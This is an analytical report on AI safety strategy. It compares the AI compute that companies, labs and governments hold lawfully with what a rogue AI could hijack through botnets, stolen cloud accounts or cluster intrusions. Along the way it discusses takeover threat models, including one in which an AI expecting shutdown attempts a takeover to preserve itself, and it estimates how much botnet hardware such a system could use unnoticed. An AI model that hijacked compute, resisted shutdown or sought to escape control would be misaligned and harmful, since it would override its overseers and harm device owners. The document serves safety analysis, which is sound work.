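# Compute held by legitimate actors versus compute a rogue AI could hijack

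## The pre-emption argument and the terms of the comparison

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Companies, governments and laboratories hold it lawfully, in data centres that they own or rent. An AI system outside human control could try to take some by infecting other people's devices, using stolen cloud accounts or breaking into computing clusters. How these two amounts compare matters to a dispute in AI safety over whether AI systems that do what people want can protect the world from one that does not, when only the protectors have to stay within the law.

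The dispute took shape in June 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that humanity was on course to lose control of advanced AI and die of it. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, replied with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed with much of the essay, and thought powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup that left little opportunity to resist. They disagreed on many other points, including what could prevent this.

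### The claim about "free energy"

Yudkowsky's hopes rested on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that an AI laboratory would take with the help of an aligned AI (one that pursues the goals people intend). In many of his examples, the laboratory gains overwhelming hard power and then uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano called the idea misguided. He pointed out that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

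Christiano expected many smaller contributions to reduce the danger instead. Aligned systems would advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous misaligned AI is, and consume the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. By free energy he means opportunities for a misaligned AI to gain money, machines or influence that nobody has yet used up or closed.

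Christiano gave examples in the discussion under the post. Aligned AI systems could take the jobs that misaligned ones could have done, leaving misaligned systems less to earn. They could improve the technology of armies and police forces so that a misaligned AI had no significant advantage over them. They could also make computers very hard to hack, ordinarily through better defences. In the worst case, he added, aligned systems would quickly compromise any vulnerable machine themselves before a misaligned system could use it.

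The pre-emption argument is the general form of this claim: aligned AI will already have used up or closed the opportunities that a misaligned AI would need. (It is a close relative of Christiano's earlier "strategy-stealing assumption", on which people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy a misaligned AI would use to gain influence.)

Christiano expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, by doing research and development much as humans do. He argues that by the time a system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would already have killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. A newly escaped AI would therefore face many capable competitors. Someone who expects one system to leap far ahead of the rest has less reason to accept the pre-emption argument, since those competitors would not yet exist to consume anything.

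### The objection

A reply in the same thread listed free energy that aligned AI would leave untouched, in some cases because people would not trust their AI enough. They might still refuse to let a supposedly aligned system secure their own nuclear weapons, hack into an enemy's, or repeatedly redesign itself. An out-of-control system would not need their permission.

Other opportunities require someone to break laws or norms, get an implausible number of people to agree, or immediately make large sacrifices for an uncertain benefit. In the reply, the commenter imagined that the only workable protection against self-replicating nanobots might be defensive nanobots, which would spread through the biosphere, harm wildlife and cross national borders. The commenter doubted that anyone would deploy them, and equally doubted that people would use a trick for melting every unapproved AI chip on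 the planet, or even look for one.

The reply also raised opportunities that serve goals no human has, such as stripping the oxygen from the atmosphere. In these cases the attacker and defender have different tasks, and the attacker's may be far easier. A rogue AI could choose whichever of these opportunities is least well defended.

One commenter agreed that better security reduces the number of computers a misaligned AI can steal, much as a more efficient stock market reduces what it can earn by trading, but still worried that an intelligent adversary would attack the weakest point. Defenders who cannot know which point is weakest have to strengthen them all, so each unit of real protection takes a lot of work. Another commenter said that if some free energy can be consumed only by drastic means, then consuming it looks a lot like the pivotal act that Christiano wanted to avoid, and thought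 this was plausibly the main crux between the two strategies.

Byrnes (2022) developed the objection at length in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Byrnes names limited resources as a reason good systems might fail to stop a bad one, along with distrust and the advantage of attack over defence. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remedies he considers are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly systems that do not submit to human correction, or building a massive defence system.

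The pre-emption objection concerns law, ethics and trust. Aligned AI cannot consume all the free energy, meaning the opportunities a rogue AI would take, because the people in charge of it will not let it take some of them.

### Why a vulnerable computer is the plainest case

Computers with security flaws, one of Christiano's examples, are common, while the nanobot and atmospheric oxygen examples are speculative. The computer example also reduces the disagreement to one concrete choice.

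If an owner has neglected a machine, an aligned AI can tell them about the flaw or help the software's maker fix it. If the owner accepts the repair, nobody has broken a rule. But if the owner never answers, the machine stays vulnerable unless a defender breaks in to fix it, which is a crime in most countries whatever the intent. Christiano's worst case, in which aligned AI gets to vulnerable machines first, therefore involves the conduct that the objection says people will not allow. The objection mostly doesn't apply to his preferred case, better defences, but these protect only machines whose owners or suppliers cooperate.

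The vulnerable computer also differs from the oxygen example in that either side could occupy the same machine, so the two compete for it. The compute at stake is also measurable, because a computer supplies a certain number of operations per second for a certain number of hours, whereas nobody can put a figure on the free energy in geopolitics. One can add up the compute a rogue AI might gain from machines that law-abiding systems leave alone and compare it with what law-abiding actors already have.

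Such a sum would matter little against a sufficiently capable opponent. Christiano grants that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm. But the earliest rogue systems may be less capable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI expecting shutdown or deletion might sensibly attempt a takeover with a low chance of success, since the alternative is certain defeat. It might also overrate its chances or misread the situation. The essay concludes that if competent power-seeking emerges at all, it could plausibly appear first in systems that are about as capable as humanity or less so. A system without a decisive lead in ability is seriously constrained by how much hardware it can get.

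### Whose compute is whose

Lawful holdings are the compute that companies, states, laboratories and others own or rent legally. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts for its own ends, outside the control of any person or organisation. This excludes an AI that criminals direct, although past crimes are useful evidence of what a rogue AI might manage.

Hijacked compute is compute that someone uses without its owner's permission. One form is a botnet, a set of infected devices, often home computers, routers or cameras, that one party commands remotely. Another is LLMjacking, the use of someone else's paid or self-hosted language model, typically through a stolen account or access key. An intruder can also take over machines inside a data centre or research cluster. The term applies regardless of motive, so a machine that an aligned AI seized to protect it would count as hijacked too. Computers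 that a rogue AI rented with money it had earned would not count, and belong with Christiano's example about jobs.

Legitimate actors rent compute as well as own it. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, attributes chips to their owners rather than their users. Most belong to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. Adding a developer's rented chips to their owner's total would count them twice.

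Owning or renting compute does not guarantee control over how it is used. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a large part of Google's compute is not available to Google DeepMind, the company's own AI laboratory, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other internal work. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may earn revenue from that hardware but lack the operational control to switch it to research. Anyone who wanted to use such chips against a rogue AI would face the same obstacle, since the party able to redirect them may be neither the laboratory whose model they run nor a customer with any interest in the problem.

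Hijacking separates control from ownership, so a hijacked data-centre chip still appears in its owner's total. A careful comparison has to subtract it from that total before adding it to the rogue's. If lawful owners had 100 units of compute and a rogue took 10 of them, the ratio would be nine to one, not ten to one. Infected home computers need no such correction, because the ownership estimates are based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers.

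### What the compute does, and how to measure it

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. To train a model, chips process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or carry out a task.

Inference and training would serve different purposes for a rogue AI. If it had a copy of its own weights, it could keep working and run more copies of itself on inference alone. To produce a more capable successor, it would probably also need training, which usually requires many chips in constant, rapid communication. With LLMjacking it would not need weights, since the model already runs on someone else's machines, but it would then be using a different model's abilities.

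Chips vary so much in power that counting them would mislead. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e: the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The measure is the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. These are calculations on numbers stored in a compact format, which Epoch AI chose because it understands the format to be in wide use both for inference and for training at the major laboratories. An H100's specification is 1,979 trillion such operations per second. The conversion is:

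H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The total for a mixed fleet is the sum of the H100e for each type of chip. If a chip does not support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit performance instead.

The H100e is based on specifications on paper, and real performance can differ. For example, Nvidia developed the H20 chip for China after the United States tightened its export rules. By the figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, about 1.5 million H20s amount to only some 224,000 H100e, or roughly 0.15 each, but the H20 can move data to and from its memory unusually fast. A language model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text, so fast memory can matter more for inference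 than raw arithmetic, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that purpose. An H100e total also leaves out the connections between chips, which are one of the main differences between a data centre and scattered infected home computers.

H100e is also a rate, so the work done depends on how long it is sustained, and any figure for hijacked compute needs a duration. A rogue AI that held 1,000 H100e for a week before the owners noticed would get 168,000 H100e-hours. A lawful owner running 20 H100s continuously for a year would get slightly more.

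The estimates are rough. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two. A 20% difference between lawful and hijacked compute would therefore be too small to be meaningful, but a hundredfold difference would remain large even if the estimates were well off.

The empirical question is whether lawful holdings are larger than the compute a rogue AI could realistically hijack, after discounting hijacked machines for what they can actually do. A second question is whether the larger total settles the dispute between Christiano and his critics. It may not, because lawful owners bought their chips to serve customers, train models and rank advertisements, and the defensive share, the fraction they actually use against rogue AI, could be small. If lawful holdings were a thousand times the size of hijacked compute but owners used only a thousandth of them for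 defence, the two sides would be evenly matched. The objection was about permission from the start, and it is also unclear how far more compute can make up for actions that law and distrust rule out.

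## How much AI compute companies, countries and laboratories hold

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so any figure for lawful holdings is an estimate. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, which adds up sales and then separately estimates who owns the chips, who uses them and which countries they are in. It estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. By mid-2026, total sales had reached roughly 31 million H100e.

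### From chip sales to running machines

The sales data cover the five largest designers of dedicated AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The method varies because each company discloses different information, as You, Somala and Edelman explain in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025). For Nvidia and AMD, they divide revenue by an estimated price per chip. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the third quarter of 2024, worth nearly $20 billion at $25,000 each.

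Google orders its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so the TPU estimate starts from Broadcom's reported AI revenue. Amazon discloses less, so the estimate for its Trainium2 chips starts from the about 1.3 million at two campuses it built for Anthropic and assumes that these were about half of the total. The Huawei estimate combines figures from outside analysts.

Google's older TPU v5e counts as about 0.2 H100e, while Nvidia's more recent GB200 counts as about 2.5. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025. Their combined computing power was also about 20 million H100e, so the average chip was roughly as powerful as an H100. Nvidia supplied about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing power.

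A chip starts working some time after it is sold. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Someone then has to build the server, ship it to a data centre, install it and connect it. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and said later that year that it took weeks.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) accounts for the delay between a chip's sale and its operation. If the delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, or about 12 million H100e.

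Epoch AI also does not deduct retired chips, which inflates the total slightly, and leaves out smaller chip designers and Nvidia's sales before 2022, which lowers it. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, where the plausible range for Trainium2 is 2 to 3 million chips. The 90% interval for the 791,000 Nvidia chips in the example above is 676,000 to 930,000.

If the 20 million total were as uncertain as a typical single estimate, the true figure could be from 13 to 30 million. The uncertainty is probably smaller, because Nvidia accounts for most of the total and the evidence for its part is the best.

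### Growth, and a figure for 2026

Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in total computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, cumulative sales would rise from 12 million H100e by mid-2025 to about 31 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026.

Recent sales lead to much the same answer. The total rose from 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 to 20 million at the end of December, so buyers were acquiring about 4 million a quarter. If that rate grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2024, buyers would have added about 11 million in the first half of 2026. Both calculations rely on the same underlying data, so this is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence.

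Even with a two-quarter lag between sale and operation, everything sold by mid-2026 should be running by the end of the year. About 31 million H100e is therefore a reasonable, slightly cautious estimate of lawful compute operating in December 2026. With a one-quarter lag and steady sales growth, the estimate would be nearer 39 million.

The 2.5-fold figure is the growth in compute sold per quarter, compared with the same quarter a year earlier. At that rate, sales double about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, sales grew roughly sixfold. The stock, which is all the compute sold to date, tripled during 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the stock's average growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year.

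The stock is the sum of past sales, so its growth rate approaches that of sales as the early years become a small part of the total. This is roughly what has happened, with growth in the stock falling from 3 times a year to 2.6. Epoch AI finds some sign that sales themselves are slowing, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, meanwhile, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e.

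At this pace, buyers acquired about three-fifths of the mid-2026 stock in the preceding twelve months. Old chips make up little of the total, so ignoring retirements barely changes the estimate. Such fast growth also quickly makes any comparison with hijacked compute out of date. If the amount a rogue AI could hijack stayed the same, its size as a share of lawful holdings would fall by more than half each year.

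### Who owns it

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is about 14 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by then. Google alone held around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of Google's H100e were in TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e.

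Epoch AI estimates how Nvidia's chips are divided among buyers by combining the company's statements about its customers with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Nvidia's top five customers provided a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 21% of that revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8% to Oracle. The hyperscalers' share of all AI compute is higher than their share of Nvidia's sales because Google and Amazon also own many chips that they designed themselves.

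Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the larger American hyperscalers. The rest belonged to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many other buyers that Epoch AI has not fully broken down.

Ownership is a loose term here. Some data centres that Epoch AI credits to a technology company belong partly to property developers or outside investors, and others serve as collateral for loans. When it comes to stopping or redirecting a computer, the company that operates it matters more than its investors.

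### Where the chips are

Taiwanese plants package almost all advanced AI chips, so customs records can help trace where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records and estimates of domestic production to report that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, says the American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also put China's share of chips at about 18%, but China gets less computing power from them because it relies more on weaker chips.

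The 10% for China is about twice the share that Chinese companies own in the ownership data. Most of the gap is probably due to smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out. Chips made in China explain little of it, since the data already include Huawei's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That would make the total around 2 million, or 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

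The dates also differ, as the ownership figure stops at the end of 2025. Location and ownership differ too. Chinese companies rent computers in other countries, and these computers count neither as theirs nor as being in China. American hyperscalers build data centres abroad, so American companies control more than the 72% that is in the US.

Other estimates agree about the United States. IFP, an American think tank, puts the American share at roughly 75%, as does *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an analysis of large AI computing clusters. That analysis put China at 15%, but the figure is a share of the compute in its own database and dates from a time when Chinese companies held more of the world's compute.

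### What governments hold

Nobody seems to have a good total for the compute that governments own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that governments' and universities' share of computing performance shrank as companies expanded, and described AI supercomputers as having turned from scientific tools into industrial machines. The figures for China cover chips sold to companies based there, so they do not show how much the Chinese state owns.

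El Capitan, the US government supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, contains about 44,500 AMD chips of a type that You and colleagues describe as designed more for scientific computing than for AI. By Epoch AI's conversion, they amount to about 44,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Even if several governments owned machines like this, and more that they did not disclose, they would still hold far less compute than one hyperscaler.

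States influence far more compute than they own. American export rules, for example, determine which chips Nvidia may sell in China. But to use a large amount of compute against a rogue AI, a state would probably have to get it from private companies.

### What the leading laboratories use

Counting by laboratory means counting the compute each one uses, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

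| Laboratory | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI has the most direct basis, since the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI converts this to chips by estimating how much power each type needs once it is in a server. The capacity would support about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, or about 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix resembled what Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, so its estimate falls between the two. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025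 gives a similar figure of 1.64 million H100e.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, which would suggest a smaller fleet, though it may pay less for its chips or have added most of them late in the year. The Amazon campus that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, provides some physical evidence. It held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rents a lot of other hardware from Amazon and Google.

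The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its advertising and recommendation systems need some of the rest. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it mostly used its own data centres, whose size Epoch AI can estimate directly.

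The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two. Much of the rest presumably went to smaller AI developers, openly available models, and systems for tasks such as recommending videos or studying proteins.

The leading laboratories' share is likely to rise. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and that their compute grows a third faster than the world total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

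OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so the companies that run the data centres can physically disconnect them, whatever the contracts say. This affects the dispute over pre-emption in two ways. If a laboratory lost control of a model running on rented machines, the cloud company could also shut it down. But a laboratory could turn its rented compute against a rogue AI only while the cloud company allowed it, and the cloud company might see legal or commercial risks that the laboratory did not. In 2026, Anthropic began to depend on a direct competitor when it started renting compute from SpaceXAI.

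### The largest sites

A few very large campuses hold much of this compute. The table shows Epoch AI's latest estimates as of early June 2026, and the size it expected each site to reach later in the year.

| Site | Owner | Users | Estimate by early June 2026 (H100e) | Projection for 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 (April) | 1.1 million (July) |
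| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 (May) | 1.0 million (October) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 (May) | 1.0 million (November) |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 (March) | 820,000 (June) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 (February) | 740,000 (June) |

Another site, being built by the data-centre company QTS in Cedar Rapids, was due to reach about 990,000 H100e in November. Construction schedules slip, so the projections are uncertain, but Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. If Colossus 2 reached its projected size, it holds about 3.5% of the 31 million H100e estimated for late 2026. China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and Alibaba's at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January.

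The record for AI compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100e. The world's total stock has grown more slowly, so the biggest sites have been gaining share. By September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

### How much is idle or could be redirected

The share of this compute that could go to defense depends on how much of it is idle and how much its owners or users could divert from other work.

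AI compute was in short supply in 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from another American think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint and finds that demand has outrun many manufacturers' forecasts. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. IFP reports that hyperscalers cite a lack of compute as a significant limit on their cloud business and face growing backlogs in their own chip orders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that demand for text generated by language models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. These findings don't show how much hardware is unused at a given moment, but companies probably wouldn't pay higher prices while leaving many working chips switched off.

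The largest idle stock is probably uninstalled hardware. The lags described earlier imply that buyers had 4 to 8 million H100e at the end of 2025 that were not yet running. These chips would have been little help in an emergency, because they were in transit, in half-built servers or waiting for a building and power. Politics can also keep chips idle. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If the number is right, those chips are about 2% of the world's stock.

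Compute for defence would therefore have to come mostly from machines that are already busy, and some of their work is easier to interrupt than the rest. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and doing research, which includes training new models. If the same split held at the end of the year, OpenAI could have freed about 870,000 H100e by pausing research, without cutting off any customers. Meta reportedly used about half of its compute in mid-2025 to recommend posts and advertisements. Interrupting this work would harm few people but cost Meta a lot of money, because these systems support its main business.

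Cloud companies have less freedom to redirect their compute, because customers have paid for the machines and may depend on them. The provider would have to break contracts to take them back. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud division, so Google could not easily redirect a large part of what it holds.

Large blocks of compute sometimes move from one company to another. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its first large data centre, to Anthropic. The site has about 300,000 H100e, and the deal, which also covers part of Colossus 2, is worth up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI's compute went to Anthropic because Anthropic was willing to pay a great deal for it. There is no obvious buyer of compute for defence against a rogue AI before an emergency, unless a government or a group of companies decides to fund it.

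The cost of compute for defence depends heavily on how long it is needed. One per cent of the stock in late 2026 is about 310,000 H100e, slightly more than Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. At that price, 310,000 H100e would cost about $100 million for a week and $5 billion for a year, and rather more after the price rises of 2026. A hyperscaler could pay for the week itself, but a permanent defence on that scale would be a major budget item even for a government.

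## What infected home computers and devices could supply

The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 had millions of machines, but most were television boxes, cameras and routers that can do almost no AI work. A rogue AI would want home computers with good graphics chips, which are much scarcer. Ten million infected home computers, a generous number compared with past botnets, might supply about 15,000 H100e.

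### What the counts measure

Reports of a botnet's size often count internet addresses rather than machines. Internet providers regularly give customers new addresses, so one infected computer can appear under many. Counts can also be too low, because several computers in a home or office may share an address. According to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), changing addresses start to distort a count once it covers more than 24 hours. Over ten days in 2009, about 183,000 computers infected with malware called Torpig appeared under 1.25 million addresses, including one computer that appeared under 694.

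911 S5 was a network of infected home computers that criminals rented to hide where their internet traffic came from. The FBI's director called it probably the largest botnet ever. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, the network included millions of Windows computers, with more than 19 million IP addresses, between 2014 and July 2022. Far fewer were available at any one time. In the service's last month, Krebs on Security (2022) reported that University of Sherbrooke researchers had found about 120,000 computers for rent, while a co-founder of the security company Spur estimated nearly 200,000.

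Reports on Sality, a botnet that dated from 2003 and consisted of ordinary computers, show how easily the two kinds of count get confused. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, wrote that it had infected more than 11 million devices. But Europol's figure was 11 million addresses, with a peak of up to one million machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Just over 15,000 machines were still connected when investigators cut the botnet off from its operator in August 2026, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

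The gap can be even wider for botnets made of household devices. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked two of them, Hajime and Mozi, for eight months and found over 50 times as many addresses as there were active machines on an average day. Some of the difference must be real turnover, as owners replaced or restarted devices and others became infected. The paper's cautious counting method may also have missed some machines in Mozi.

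Most published figures for the big botnets of 2025 and 2026 are device counts. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) gives one for BadBox 2.0, which Google was suing to shut down. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives a combined count for Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. Krebs's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) gives one for XCPE, which Google and its partners took down in November 2026.

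| Botnet | Main devices | Addresses over time | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | Home Windows computers | Over 19 million, 2014–2022 | 120,000 to 200,000 for rent in 2022 |
| Sality | Ordinary computers | Over 11 million, 2003–2026 | Up to 1 million at its peak |
| Hajime | Internet-connected devices | 882,000 in eight months | About 14,000 a day |
| Mozi | Internet-connected devices | 920,000 in eight months | About 17,000 a day |
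| BadBox 2.0 | Television boxes and other Android devices | – | Over 10 million |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | Video recorders, webcams and routers | – | Over 3 million together |
| XCPE | Television boxes | – | Over 1.3 million |

Device counts are uncertain too. Akamai, an internet company that helped with the operation against Aisuru and Kimwolf, estimated that those two had between 1 and 4 million devices. The founder of Synthient, a company that tracks such networks, told Krebs that the figure of 1.3 million for XCPE was very conservative. Google's partners expected the takedown to cut off criminals' access to at least 10 million more devices, but Google may have already counted some of these in BadBox 2.0, so adding up the table's rows would probably count some devices twice.

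### Why routers, cameras and television boxes hardly matter

The criminals behind these botnets mainly wanted the devices' internet connections. They sold access to customers who routed traffic through the devices, used the devices to fake clicks on advertisements, or had them send data to a victim at the same time to knock it offline. Some of the attacks from Aisuru and the three other botnets reached a record of about 30 terabits per second. Even a webcam can take part in such an attack because sending data requires very little computation.

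Cheap devices have small processors designed for tasks such as decoding video, so each can supply little of the calculation that AI work needs. The BadBox 2.0 botnet included tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems as well as television boxes, according to TechRadar's *Google sues alleged hackers behind BadBox 2.0 botnet which has infected millions*. If each of its 10 million devices could perform 100 billion 8-bit operations per second, which is plausible for a cheap television box, together they would amount to about 500 H100e, even if all of them ran constantly at full speed. Routers and cameras are usually weaker still.

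Even the figure of 500 is too high, because these devices have too little memory to hold a capable language model. A rogue AI could still use them to communicate or attack others, but they would not let it run many more copies of itself.

### Home computers with graphics chips

Graphics chips are much better suited to AI because they do many simple calculations at once, as data-centre AI chips do. A rough estimate of what a botnet of home computers could supply is:

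H100e = infected computers × share with a usable graphics chip × power of that chip relative to an H100 × share of time available

If 10 million computers are infected, 5% have a usable graphics chip, the average chip has a tenth of an H100's power and each is available 30% of the time, the result is:

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 15,000 H100e

That is about a twentieth of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

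The Torpig botnet suggests a low estimate of about 200,000 infected computers, and Sality at its peak suggests a middle estimate of 1 million. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, reported a case in between, with hundreds of thousands of infected computers. Ten million is a reasonable high estimate. 911 S5 may have infected a comparable number over eight years, but it seems never to have had close to that many available at once. However, a capable rogue AI might infect more computers than any criminal group has.

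The share of infected computers with a usable graphics chip is the weakest estimate. The range of 2% to 20%, with a central estimate of 5%, is a judgement, because counts of infected computers do not normally record what graphics chips they have. Most home and office computers rely on basic graphics built into the main processor. People who buy powerful graphics cards are mostly gamers, designers and other enthusiasts. Infected machines are also likely to be older than average, especially in a botnet like Sality, whose malware was 23 years old.

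Manufacturers' specifications are a better guide to the chips' computing power. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4060, a popular mid-range gaming card, has a peak of about 121 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.06 H100e. The much more expensive RTX 4090 reaches about 0.33 H100e. An average of 0.1 H100e is therefore somewhat optimistic for a mixed group of home computers. A low value of 0.03 equals half the peak output of an RTX 4060, and a high value of 0.2 would require most owners to have expensive cards.

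Torpig also provides some evidence on availability, since about a third of its infected computers were active at any given time. But a computer that is switched on may be busy. Someone playing a game would quickly notice another program using the graphics card, and even an idle computer gets hot and noisy when its card runs at full power. The low value of 10% allows for this, while 60% would require many owners to leave their computers on day and night and notice nothing.

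The last column of the table shows how much each factor changes the result when the other three stay at their middle values. With all four at their middle values, the botnet supplies 1,500 H100e.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Resulting range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected home computers | 200,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 300–15,000 |
| Share with a usable graphics chip | 2% | 5% | 20% | 600–6,000 |
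| Power relative to an H100 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 450–3,000 |
| Share of time available | 10% | 30% | 60% | 500–3,000 |

The number of infected computers matters most. It changes the result fiftyfold between its low and high values, compared with tenfold for the share with graphics chips and less for the other two factors. The botnet would supply only 12 H100e if every factor took its low value and 240,000 if every factor took its high value. The higher figure would require an enormous botnet whose victims also had unusually good hardware and rarely noticed anyone else using it. A rogue AI could more plausibly infect more machines than find such ideal victims. With the illustration's values for the other factors, 100 million computers would supply 150,000 H100e, half as much as Colossus 1.

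Counts of machines online at one moment already allow for availability, so multiplying them by 30% would discount them twice. For example, if 5% of the 200,000 computers that 911 S5 had for rent in 2022 had usable graphics chips with a tenth of an H100's power, those chips would have amounted to 1,000 H100e.

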